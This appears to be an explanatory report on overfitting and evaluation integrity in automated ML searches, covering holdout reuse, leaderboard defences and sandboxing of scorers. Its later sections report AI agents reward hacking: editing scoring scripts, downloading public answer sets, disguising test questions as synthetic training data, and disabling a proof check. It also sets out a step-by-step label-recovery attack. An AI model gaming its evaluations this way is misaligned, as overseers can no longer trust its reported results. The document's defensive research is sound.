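A search at Carnegie Mellon University had a very different result. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Testing such agents is expensive, so the researchers wanted to choose a few tasks that would predict an agent's score on a full benchmark. In one experiment, they asked a coding agent to find a good way to choose the tasks. They gave it six models' results on 107 tasks and withheld a seventh model's results.

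Each method the agent proposed had to choose 32 tasks and use them to estimate a model's score on all 107. The researchers fitted the method to five of the six models and measured its error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. They told the agent only the average error, and the agent revised its method. Over 34 methods, the average error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On the seventh model, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

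Without the seventh model, the final method would have looked almost perfect. Each method was validated on a model it had not been fitted to, but the agent kept revising its methods against the same six models, whose full results it could read. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, so some choices are bound to match six known scores almost exactly by coincidence. Such a match gives no reason to expect that the same choice will match a seventh.

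A version is much less likely to fit thousands of labels by coincidence. To score two points above its true accuracy on 5,000 messages, one of the overnight versions would have to get 100 more right than expected. That is nearly five standard errors, which happens by chance about once in a million tries. An agent that sees only the total score also cannot tell which messages a version got wrong.

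In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested agents under roughly these conditions. They used eight data sets, each with at least 5,000 validation items, on problems from census records to image recognition. The agents tried up to several hundred changes and saw only the overall score. On every data set, validation scores stayed close to scores on data the agents never used.

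The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of the 102 points they checked, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Agents had often trained on the validation examples. The Carnegie Mellon agent's failure could therefore be due partly to what it could read and partly to the small number of models. That experiment does not separate these causes, and because it held back only one model, it is also weak evidence of how the methods would perform on other models.

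Having thousands of messages does not help if the company needs the classifier to work on a different kind of message. Suppose its 5,000 messages come from six countries and it plans to use the classifier in a seventh. The agent may find rules that suit how customers complain in those six but fail in the seventh, and a test set drawn from the same six would not reveal the problem. For judging how well the classifier will work in a new country, the company has six examples rather than 5,000. It should keep at least one whole country out of the search, and preferably more, since one country might be unusual.

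### The cost of reserving data

Messages in a search, selection or test set cannot also train the classifier. AIRA2 held back 20% of its labelled data this way and did not retrain its final candidates on all the data, yet it still did much better than the self-scoring version. In a 2018 study summarised by Schneider and colleagues, however, Lévesque tuned one kind of classifier on 118 data sets and found that a separate selection set made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search.

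Brilliantov and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in 12-hour runs of independent attempts. Reserving a hidden validation set narrowed the gap between the chosen candidate and the best one from 5.4 points to 4.5. But it also left less data for training, and the best candidate's percentile rank fell from 68.0 to 66.0, while the chosen candidate's fell from 62.6 to 61.6. Giving every attempt the same starting point and validation method cut the gap to 2.0, but the chosen candidate was again slightly worse, at 61.2. A smaller gap is of little use if it comes from making the best candidate worse. However, the differences between the chosen candidates are well within the margin of error, and the authors caution against strong conclusions.

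Unlike AIRA2, this set-up used validation scores only at the end, to choose among finished attempts. A misleading score could lead to a worse choice but could not misdirect later attempts. That may be why a hidden validation set helped AIRA2 much more.

Benchmarks differ in how far they separate the data used to search, to select and to report. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same validation data for search and selection. The agent gets 100 steps, and the software then takes the version with the best validation score and tests it once on data the agent never saw. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses different data for each purpose. Its agents write programs that steer simulated robots and vehicles, and get 128 practice episodes to improve them. The server then chooses a version using 16 hidden cases and reports its performance on 32 others. With only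 16 cases, the server may often choose the wrong version, but the reported score is still a fair estimate for whichever version it chose.

If the complaints company can keep only one dataset separate, it should be the test set. It could use 3,000 of its 5,000 messages for both search and selection and keep 2,000 for the test. The best overnight score would be up to 1.2 points too high on average, which does little harm as long as nobody reports it. The test score would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, and reducing that to one point would require about 3,500 test messages. A separate selection set is more useful when there are plenty of labelled messages, or when the search set is so small that chance could easily determine which candidate scores best.

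After the test, the company may want to retrain the winning classifier on all its messages. This often improves the classifier, but the test score applies only to the model before retraining. The company could test the retrained model on a labelled sample of next month's messages.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well the classifier handles rare messages. If one message in 100 is about an overheating appliance, a test set of 2,000 contains about 20 of these. Even if the classifier caught 18 of the 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Before closing any messages unread, the company should collect a few hundred overheating complaints and test the classifier on them separately.

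## Limiting how much the optimiser learns from each test

Suppose the complaints company labels 5,000 new messages and keeps them as a test set on a machine the agent cannot reach. The best classifier from the first overnight search scores 88%, but the manager wants 90%. The engineer runs another search, tests again, gets 88.6% and tries a third time. After 50 tests, a classifier reaches 90%. Nobody read the test messages during these searches, but the engineer used every score to decide what to try next, so the 5,000 labels helped shape the final classifier.

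*Adaptive reuse* means testing on the same data repeatedly, with each new attempt shaped by earlier scores. It can inflate scores more than picking the best of 50 versions fixed in advance, because later attempts can build on features that helped earlier ones only by chance.

### Learning labels from scores

Anyone who sees exact scores can work out the labels one at a time. An analyst first submits a list that marks every message as praise, then changes the first answer to "complaint" and submits again. If the score rises, the first message is a complaint. Repeating this for each of the 5,000 messages reveals every label after 5,001 submissions. The company could stop this by rounding scores to the nearest tenth of a point, since changing one answer moves the score by 0.02 points.

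Rounding does not stop a subtler attack, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe for data-science contests:

1. Fill in all the labels by coin flip, and repeat this to get many random lists.
2. Submit each list and keep those that score above 50%.
3. For each message, take the majority answer among the lists kept.

Each list that scores above 50% agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 50 random lists, the majority answers would get about 52% of the 5,000 messages right, with 500 lists about 57%, and with 5,000 lists about 71%. The danger is therefore greater for automated searches that make thousands of attempts. On new messages, the same method would still get only about 50% right. The attack works even if the scores are off by up to 1.4 points.

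An analyst can also overfit a test set without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes that showed the same correlation with the label in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on both sets. It overfitted the held-out data because the analyst used that data both to check each attribute, which looks like good practice, and to score the finished classifier.

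### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data (the "holdout"). The analyst can use the training data freely. For each model the analyst submits, the program does the following:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training accuracy.
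3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with a little random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points, as in the simulation. If a classifier has 92% accuracy in training and 90% on the holdout, the program returns 92%, and the analyst learns only that the two figures are close. If the training accuracy is 97% and the holdout accuracy is 90%, the program returns roughly 90%, and the budget shrinks. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst cannot learn much from the exact point where the answers switch.

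The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. If no single message affects the answers much, the analyst cannot use them to fit a model to particular messages. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though its answers could be off by up to the 4-point threshold.

The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than most companies have. For 50 tests, a budget of one and a tolerance of ten points either way, the theorem requires about 1.3 million held-out messages at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

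Many modern models fit their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every test would exceed the threshold and use up some of the budget. But the theorem allows any other estimate in place of the training accuracy, so the company could use the score on its search set.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, solves an easier problem, which is to keep an accurate score for only the best entry so far. If a new entry beats the current record by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the entry's rounded score. Otherwise it publishes the old record again. Most of the coin-flip lists would then get the same answer, and the attacker could not tell which of them had been slightly lucky.

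The margin also limits the number of records. A margin of one point allows at most about 100, however many entries people submit. Without such a rule, an attacker can make the error grow with the square root of the number of entries. With the Ladder, it grows extremely slowly. For 5,000 messages and the best choice of margin, the theorem guarantees the record's accuracy to within about 18 points after 50 entries and about 24 points after a million. Even the first figure is too loose to be useful, but the small difference between the two shows that long searches weaken the guarantee only slightly.

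In practice the Ladder does better than this. Blum and Hardt ran their coin-flip attack on 4,000 labels against a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The score was inflated no more than one would expect from picking the best of many random lists, while an ordinary leaderboard overstated the result badly. They also replayed 1,785 real entries from a contest on Kaggle, which hosts such contests, through the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Entrants had barely overfitted in that contest, so the replay shows only that the Ladder did no harm there.

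A competitor with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel agents, each with its own record, amount to separate accounts, so a company that runs eight of them should compare all their candidates with one shared record.

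### One bit per test

Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback to a single bit. Their agent submits a model and learns only whether it beat the best so far on the validation data. An improvement of even one example counts. Before the search begins, the researchers fix the maximum number of submissions, T, and the number of improvements at which the search stops.

Their proof works by counting. Once the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, the agent's next model depends only on the string of yes and no answers so far. In principle, someone could list every model that might ever hold the record before looking at the validation data. The first submission always counts as an improvement. The model at the j-th improvement then depends only on which of the other T − 1 submissions produced the remaining j − 1 improvements. The number of possible models is therefore at most

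N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1),

the number of ways to pick j − 1 items from T − 1.

For any one model on the list, the chance that its score on n examples is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Adding this up over all N_j models and solving for ε gives the margin of error at the j-th improvement:

√(ln(2N_j/δ_j) ÷ (2n)),

where δ_j is the risk of error allowed at that improvement. For 95% confidence in all of up to seven improvements, each gets a risk of 0.05/7. With 50 submissions and 5,000 examples, the margins are as follows:

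| Improvement | Possible models (N_j) | Margin of error, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

Going from one possible model to 14 million only doubles the margin, because N_j appears inside a logarithm. Bertran and colleagues also prove a tighter version for right-or-wrong scores. If the company's seventh record scored 90%, its true accuracy would lie between about 86.9% and 92.6%. A single test on 5,000 fresh messages would be accurate to about 0.8 points, so fresh data are still better when the company can get them.

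Richer feedback makes the list of possible models much longer. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on improving the software around an AI agent, gives formulas for how much different kinds of feedback can reveal. For 5,000 messages, they come to:

| Feedback after each test | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether the record improved | 1 bit |
| The exact score | about 12 bits |
| Which messages went from wrong to right or from right to wrong | about 7,900 bits |

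If the company returned exact scores for 50 tests, the same counting argument would give a margin of about 21 points. That is a worst case, and real searches usually overfit far less, but the company would have no proof that this was true of its own search.

Restricting feedback to one bit seems to do little harm to performance. Bertran and colleagues ran agents on their eight data sets with exact scores and with one-bit feedback, three times each. On held-out data, the one-bit agents did as well as the exact-score agents or slightly better on all eight. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the proved margins. The researchers suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in yes-or-no feedback. A search that depends on many tiny gains might need more detailed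 feedback.

Since the one-bit ladder accepts any higher score, some of the improvements it accepts will be due to chance. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical test in a method called REUSE, which compares the candidate with the current version on the examples that only one of them gets right. A candidate that is no better should get at most about half of these right. REUSE promotes a candidate only if it gets clearly more than half right, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible past decisions grows. The optimiser learns only which candidate, if any, REUSE promoted. Sun and colleagues suggest that earlier methods, including Bertran and colleagues', ignore the information that such decisions reveal. This seems wrong about Bertran and colleagues' method, because its bound counts every possible sequence of decisions.

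Sun and colleagues had a small language model tune a classifier of forest types for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals in each, and repeated this 30 times. They counted a promotion as false if the new version was no better than the old one on 50,000 separate examples. With 2,000 evaluation examples:

| Rule for promotion | Promotions | False promotions | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring candidate, if it beats the current version | about 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
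| REUSE | about 96 | 0 | 7.02 points |
| Equally strict test for all 1,600 possible comparisons | about 39 | 0 | 2.35 points |

The false promotions did almost no harm to the final classifier, so they matter to someone who has to defend each claimed improvement but not to someone who only wants a good model. The language model also received detailed feedback from 20,000 other examples, so the experiment does not show that a search can work without any scores.

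For the complaints company, this suggests giving the agent its full scores on the search set, and even its individual mistakes. The agent can then receive only promotion decisions from the selection set, and no results from the test set until the end.

### Reproducing a result from a short summary

Bertran and colleagues also tested how much a finished result depends on the validation data. After an agent had searched using exact scores, a second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent received the summary and the training data, but no validation data and none of the original code. If the third agent's model does as well as the original, the original's score probably did not depend on details of the validation labels, because few such details would fit into 32 tokens.

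The fresh agents matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints, the points at which the search had found a new best model. "Matched" means reaching at least 95% of the original's score, so an 85.5% classifier counts as matching a 90% one. The three failures were on two image-recognition tasks. On six of the data sets, fresh agents given an empty summary got only about as far as the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries did matter. In another test, a fresh agent could rebuild a language model with about 30 non-standard design choices from a summary cut to 16 tokens, but not from one cut to 8.

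The researchers then applied the method to the agents that had direct access to validation data and had been told to maximise the score. This time the summaries could be up to 128 tokens long. Fresh agents failed to reproduce the score for every one of the 38 overfitted checkpoints and for 6 of the 64 others. Unlike the original agents, the fresh ones could not train on the validation examples.

This is a good result for a test that needs so few resources, but the overfitting was obvious, with validation results more than 10% better than held-out ones. The test would usually miss an inflation of one or two points, because it allows a 5% shortfall. False alarms would also matter more where overfitting is rare. If only 50 of 1,000 results were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, the test would flag all 50 along with about 89 sound ones. A failure to reproduce a result is therefore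 a reason to investigate rather than proof of overfitting, since some good strategies are too complicated for a short summary.

The one-bit bound and the summary test also provide different mathematical guarantees. The one-bit bound covers the agent's own models, provided that the validation examples are a random sample of the cases that matter, the limits were fixed beforehand and the agent has no other source of information about the labels. The summary test's guarantee covers only the fresh agent's model, and it is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 examples, the margin is about 20 points. The researchers observed on eight data sets that good strategies usually fit into short summaries, but they did not prove it.

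### Why heavily reused benchmarks have held up

Researchers have tested on the same public data sets for years with little apparent harm, but accuracy fell on new test sets that Benjamin Recht and colleagues built for two of the most heavily used, the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built the new sets in the same way as the originals. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet.

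*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that newer models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did. Each percentage point gained on the old test sets came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If years of reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, since their designers had seen more scores. Recht's team attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images.

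*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data and ranks them at the end on another. The two scores usually agreed closely, and even among the top entries any overfitting typically lowered the final score by less than one percentage point. The exceptions had unusual data. One competition had only 90 examples in its public test set, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

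This is strong evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test set does little damage. It is weaker evidence about automated searches, partly because Kaggle limits how often people can submit. Fregonara and colleagues deliberately tuned models on the test set. In 36,000 training runs, they found a real but small inflation in scores, and the ranking of models hardly changed when every model had the same advantage. However, each search tried 30 settings drawn at random, without using earlier scores to choose later ones, so the experiment measured the effect of picking the best of many settings rather than the effect of adaptive reuse.

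Much of this evidence also concerns rankings. The complaints company needs to know how many complaints its classifier will miss, and it cannot learn that from a correct ranking.

Blum and Hardt suggest one of several explanations for the lack of harm. People may mostly react only when a new model clearly beats the old record, and so behave as if they were using the Ladder. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark measures several criteria. A model can then set a record for many different weightings of the criteria, and each record reveals more about the test data. With one criterion, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models tested. In the worst case, once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number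 of models.

Allouah and Duchi demonstrated this on four language-model benchmarks. They built thousands of "routers", which send each question to one of two models at random, and combined the more successful ones by majority vote. In one version of the attack, they saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, they saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier router had done at least as well on all tasks and better on one. The combined router falsely took first place in 49% of trials on average with overall scores and in 95% with task scores. It never came first on questions held back from the attack. This was a deliberate attack with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in normal development. Still, a company that reports separate scores for every country and product should assume that its test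 set will become unreliable sooner.

Another explanation is that successful strategies can be described briefly. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but often keeps a familiar type of model with a few changed settings. There are relatively few such strategies, so one of them is unlikely to fit the test labels by chance. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang's *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) proposes measuring this by how long a description of the model would have to be for an expert who knows the field but knows nothing learned from the test set since its release. The summary test by Bertran and colleagues is a practical version of this idea, and its results support it.

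The explanation no longer holds when an agent can read individual test examples, because the agent can then put the answers into the model. It also gives little assurance when the test set is so small that even a short strategy could fit it by luck. A language model is a poor substitute for a reader who knows nothing discovered since an old benchmark was released, because its training data probably included years of papers about what works on that benchmark. A summary that names a network design in one token may therefore draw on thousands of earlier tests.

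### What query limits cannot control

A language model may even have memorised the test. If questions and answers from a public benchmark were in its training data, it can use them in its first attempt, before receiving any feedback. Limiting queries does not prevent this, and the one-bit bound no longer applies, because the agent's choices depend on the labels in a way the bound does not account for.

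Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to think that memorisation did not drive their results. The agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and fresh agents did worse when the summaries became very short. The researchers also banned ready-trained models on tasks such as ImageNet, because those models might have learned from the validation images. They acknowledge that none of this rules out memorisation, and that data collected after the language model's training ended would be a better check. Memorisation is less of a concern for the complaints company, because its messages are private and a public language model is unlikely to have seen them.

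Information can also pass from one search to the next. Askarbekuly and colleagues advise checking an agent's long-term memory, global settings and account-level data after every run, because these can pass on information that the designers never meant to share. Engineers can also carry over what they remember. If the company allows 50 tests a night and the engineer starts each new search with the lessons of the last, after a week the search has drawn on 350 test results rather than 50.

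## Keeping the scoring code and test labels out of the optimiser's reach

Limits on feedback work only if the optimiser has no other way to learn the test labels or change its score. In the complaints company's overnight run, the agent could change how the scoring script counts correct answers or copy the labels into the classifier.

*Evaluator tampering* means changing the scoring code or its report so that the score no longer reflects the model's performance. *Leakage* means that test data or labels reach the optimiser or the training run. Rescoring the same model with a clean copy of the scoring code will reveal tampering, because the score will drop. It won't reveal leakage, because the model really does get the leaked test examples right, so the score will stay inflated until the model is tested on new examples.

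### A perfect score by accident

An ordinary bug can have the same effect as tampering. Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced one agent's perfect score in a contest to a mix-up between text and numbers. The agent had to predict whether chatbot A would win a comparison, chatbot B would win, or the two would tie. Entries were scored by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better, and a perfect score of zero requires giving the correct outcome a probability of 1 every time.

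The agent wrote its own code to compute the loss. The outcome labels should have been 0, 1 and 2, but the code produced text labels such as "winner_model_a". The agent then passed 0, 1 and 2 to a standard scoring function as the expected labels. The function could not match the text to the numbers, and it returned 0.0 for any predictions instead of reporting an error. Hambardzumyan and colleagues show this with three arbitrary predictions that each give the true outcome a probability of 0.3. The function returns 0.0, but the correct loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20.

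Before starting a search, the company can catch many such bugs by scoring answer files whose correct scores it already knows. A file with every label correct should score 100%. A file that marks every message as praise should score the percentage of messages that are praise.

### Two locks for two routes

Atinafu and Cohen tested whether blocking tampering also blocks leakage. In their benchmark, published in March 2026, an agent works in a folder that holds a training script, a scoring script and the data for one of three tasks. The tasks are to predict credit risk from tables, recognise objects in small photographs, and classify sentences as positive or negative. The agent proposes edits, and the benchmark software applies them, trains the model and scores it. The agent used one of two small open language models, TinyLlama or Qwen, in each run.

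The researchers compared four sets of permissions:

- *Everything open*: the agent can edit the scoring script, and the training script can read the test data.
- *Scorer locked*: a clean copy outside the folder computes the score, so edits to the script have no effect on it.
- *Test data denied*: the training script gets an error if it tries to open the test files, but the agent can still edit the scoring script.
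- *Both locks together*.

They first ran a scripted attacker that always tried both tampering and leakage. It made 120 attempts under each set of permissions with each language model, and the results were the same for both models:

| Permissions | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% |
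| Both locks | 0% | 0% |

Because a script carried out the attacks, the table shows how the locks work rather than how agents behave.

In half of the runs without the scripted attacker, agents tried to tamper with the evaluation without being prompted. Locking the scorer made their attempted edits harmless. The logs contained no record of the training script reading test data.

The figure of one half is hard to interpret because the researchers used equal numbers of two types of agent and reported only a combined rate, which was 0.5 with both language models. The rate would be the same if one type always edited the scorer and the other never did, so it could reflect a quirk of one agent's design rather than a general tendency. The researchers also defined an attempt broadly, counting any edit to the main scoring script, whatever its purpose. But many of the edits did matter, because reported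 scores were often well above the true ones when agents could edit the scorer.

Leakage could also have occurred without being logged, because the logging ran inside the same process as the task and could miss files that another program opened for the agent.

Other tests have found quite different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its tasks let an agent skip verification steps, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with evaluation functions. The models exploited these opportunities in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Such figures depend heavily on the tasks and models, so none of them is a reliable estimate for a company's own pipeline.

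To check for false alarms, Atinafu and Cohen ran 960 episodes with an agent that made no edits, and their detectors flagged none of them. This was an easy test because an agent that does nothing gives a detector little to misjudge. The detectors might well have flagged an honest agent that repaired a bug in the scoring script.

With the inactive agent, the two locks together added about 2% to the typical running time. With active agents, locking the scorer added 25–31%, partly because these agents triggered more scoring runs, while denying access to test data added only a few per cent. With the scorer locked, the complaints company's agent would try 38 to 40 versions overnight instead of 50, which is a small loss, especially if the score would otherwise be untrustworthy.

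### When the scorer is read-only but the answers are not

A scoring script needs the correct answers. If it runs in the agent's folder with the agent's permissions, the agent can usually read them too, even if it cannot edit the script. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading AI agents in this kind of set-up. The scorer was read-only, the test answers were visible, and the instructions allowed the agents to use the answers only through the scorer.

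The researchers had also planted flaws in the data. In one task, many examples came from the same source, as when one customer sends several messages. The same sources appeared in both the training and the test data, and each had its own random offset, which no other feature could predict. An agent could do well on the test by averaging the training values for each source, but this would not work for new sources. In another task, the test examples had near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn.

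Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the final submissions as *reward hacking*, meaning they raised the score without achieving what the task was meant to measure. The rate was 82.5% with shared sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips.

Calling all of this cheating seems too harsh. An agent that averages a source's training values uses only data it was allowed to use, and in half the runs nobody had told the agents that the model must also work for new sources. Much of the blame in those runs belongs to whoever split the data. In the other half, the instructions warned against such shortcuts, but this only lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. The rate fell by 24 points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 8 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

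NIST, the US standards agency, notes that scoring functions must measure what the evaluator intends as well as resist gaming. File permissions only help prevent gaming. For example, if one unhappy customer wrote 30 of the complaints company's messages, a classifier could learn to recognise that customer's signature instead of what a complaint sounds like. The engineer should therefore put all of each customer's messages in the same set.

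### Answers on the internet

Agents may still be able to get hidden test labels if another copy is online. Meta's research agent, AIRA2, kept its labels and scoring outside the agents' containers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried it on 20 research tasks with public data. In one run, on a set of questions about company finances, an agent downloaded the original dataset, including the answers. It used a lookup table to match the test questions to their answers and scored 100%, compared with 78% for the best published result.

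AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 tasks. When the researchers read all the code, they found only six of the 11 results were clean. The problems with the other five ranged from copied answers to using models already trained on very similar tasks. The researchers consider using such models an unfair advantage but not explicit leakage.

The same problem affects agents that train language models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a partly trained language model, one graphics processor, internet access and ten hours to improve the model's score on a public benchmark. The rules banned training on the test questions, changing the evaluation software and submitting a different model. In early trials with simpler instructions, OpenAI's Codex had edited the evaluation software, and Claude had downloaded a finished model instead of training the one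 it was given. The researchers then rewrote the instructions and had a language model inspect each run's code. A run that broke the rules received the score of the model the agent started with.

In a later set of runs, this inspection produced 23 flags for contamination, where test questions or material derived from them had got into the training data. One agent loaded an entire test set and repeated it ten times, with a comment in the code about overfitting to it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote test questions into data it presented as synthetic, in one case changing only the function names. Other cases could have been honest mistakes. One public dataset stores its test questions under the name "train", and another contains problems derived from a well-known coding test.

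Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents seem better at finding ways to exploit an evaluation, but their evidence for a general link is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Kimi K2.5 scored less than half as much as Gemini but broke the rules on four benchmarks. The renamed functions are more worrying than the ranking, because a search for exact copies of test questions would miss them.

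Instructions make some difference. Prasad and colleagues found agents cheating in four of five runs after removing four of *PostTrainBench*'s rules against specific kinds of cheating, but in none of four runs with the rules in place. These samples are tiny, and the weak effect of warnings in their larger experiment is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation targeted the scorer itself in July 2026.

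The complaints company's messages are not on the internet, but the company may have other copies of the labels. If staff record "complaint resolved" in the customer database, an agent with access to it can look up many of the answers. The company needs to check everything the agent can reach, not just its working folder.

### What a fixed evaluation file protects

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), the loop he left running for two days, has three main files. `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the function that evaluates the model, `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, and `program.md` contains instructions in plain English. The agent may edit only `train.py`. Each experiment trains for five minutes, so the agent can run about 100 overnight.

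The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. A lower score is better. Counting per byte keeps the scores comparable even if the agent changes how the model splits text into pieces.

Under this design, every experiment uses the same validation text, measure and time limit, so the agent cannot compare scores from different tests by mistake, as Meta's self-scoring agents did. A reviewer also has to read changes to only one file.

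Keeping the evaluation function in `prepare.py` does not protect against an agent that breaks the rules or follows them too literally. The file stays fixed only because the agent is instructed not to change it, and Karpathy suggests disabling "all permissions", which in practice lets the agent act without asking for approval. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the code, points out that `train.py` calls the evaluation function, prints the score and enforces the time limit. An agent could therefore report a false score or train for longer without touching `prepare.py`. Search and selection also use the same validation text, so even a correctly reported final score may be slightly too good.

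According to the notes, the instructions are enough for this set-up, at least with Claude. Prasad and colleagues also saw no clear cheating when they ran *autoresearch* with five agents, even when they told the agents that funding depended on the results or set impossible targets. However, they made only a few runs, and they suggest that the detailed instructions and the requirement to log every experiment helped.

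The design is reasonable for Karpathy's purpose because he checked the promising changes outside the loop. A company that wants to publish the loop's own score needs stronger separation. At a minimum, a separate program should run the timer, load the finished model and compute the score.

### Drawing the boundary

Moving the scorer to another machine may not protect it if the agent's submission can change how the scorer works. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting agent evaluations, describes a case where the task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. The scorer was isolated from the agent and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the agent's submission contained a setting that switched off the crucial check, so the scorer gave full marks to an invalid proof.

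Blocking that setting would fix only that exploit. Zheng and colleagues instead call for a defined boundary between the work the agent controls and the computation of the score. The designer states what the agent may submit, what the scorer may read, where the score comes from and what information the agent gets back. Anything else that crosses the boundary is a violation.

The complaints company can keep the boundary narrow:

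1. The agent submits its classifier. A container with no internet access and no labels runs the classifier on the test messages and writes "complaint" or "praise" for each one.
2. A checking program rejects the file unless it has exactly one of those two words for every message.
3. A different container, which never runs any of the agent's code, compares the words with the labels and computes the accuracy.
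4. The agent receives only the feedback that the company has decided to allow.

The classifier and the labels are never in the same place, so the classifier cannot look up the answers while it runs. A list restricted to two permitted words also cannot contain a setting that changes the scorer. If the scorer crashes, it should give no score, because treating a crash as a pass rewards any submission that can crash the scorer. Zheng and colleagues found that isolating the scorer did not fix this problem.

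The BenchShield software checks the boundary between an agent and the scoring code and test labels in two stages. Before a run, it maps the files, permissions and network connections and looks for routes by which the agent could reach protected information or improperly influence the score. During the run, it records events on the host computer, such as which files enter the scoring process, because a transcript of the agent's actions may not show what the scorer used. BenchShield was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had exploited a weakness, compared with 36% for a detector that used only transcripts.

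A weakness in a task does not prove that any particular run was dishonest. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, agents had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer, and the hidden answers were available in a public repository. One agent downloaded the answers and another built a real solution from the files provided. Both got full marks. BenchShield therefore has four possible verdicts:

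- *Checked*: the run passed the checks.
- *VectorExposed*: the task had a weakness, but the records do not show that the agent used it.
- *AgentViolation*: the records show that the agent used a forbidden route.
- *Inconclusive*: there is not enough evidence to decide.

If the complaints company finds that the agent could have read the labels, it should fix the pipeline and test the classifier on new messages. It should not accuse the agent, or the engineer who ran it, without evidence that someone used the labels.

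Zheng and colleagues report at least one exploit in 69% of the 456 runs that people had judged by hand. These runs came from a pool of more than 31,000 and include deliberately provoked exploits, so the figure does not measure how often agents cheat in normal use. BenchShield cannot determine from file records alone whether a permitted action defeats the purpose of a task, so it uses AI auditors for such questions and keeps their judgements separate from the recorded events.

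### Signs of a breached boundary

A reviewer usually starts work after the run has finished, using the score, some code and perhaps a log. Several signs justify a closer look, though most also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The scoring script, or a file it loads, differs from the approved copy. | Someone fixed a real bug. All earlier scores then need recalculating. |
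| A clean copy of the scorer gives the same model a different score. | Scores can vary slightly. They differed in 11 of Atinafu and Cohen's 240 fully open runs with an inactive agent. |
| The score is perfect or far above every earlier result. | The scoring code has a bug, or the task is easy. |
| The code contains test questions, lookup tables or long lists of fixed answers. | Some lists are legitimate, such as a list of product names. |
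| The logs show that the agent opened test files or downloaded a public copy of the benchmark. | The agent mistook test data for training data, or never used what it opened. |
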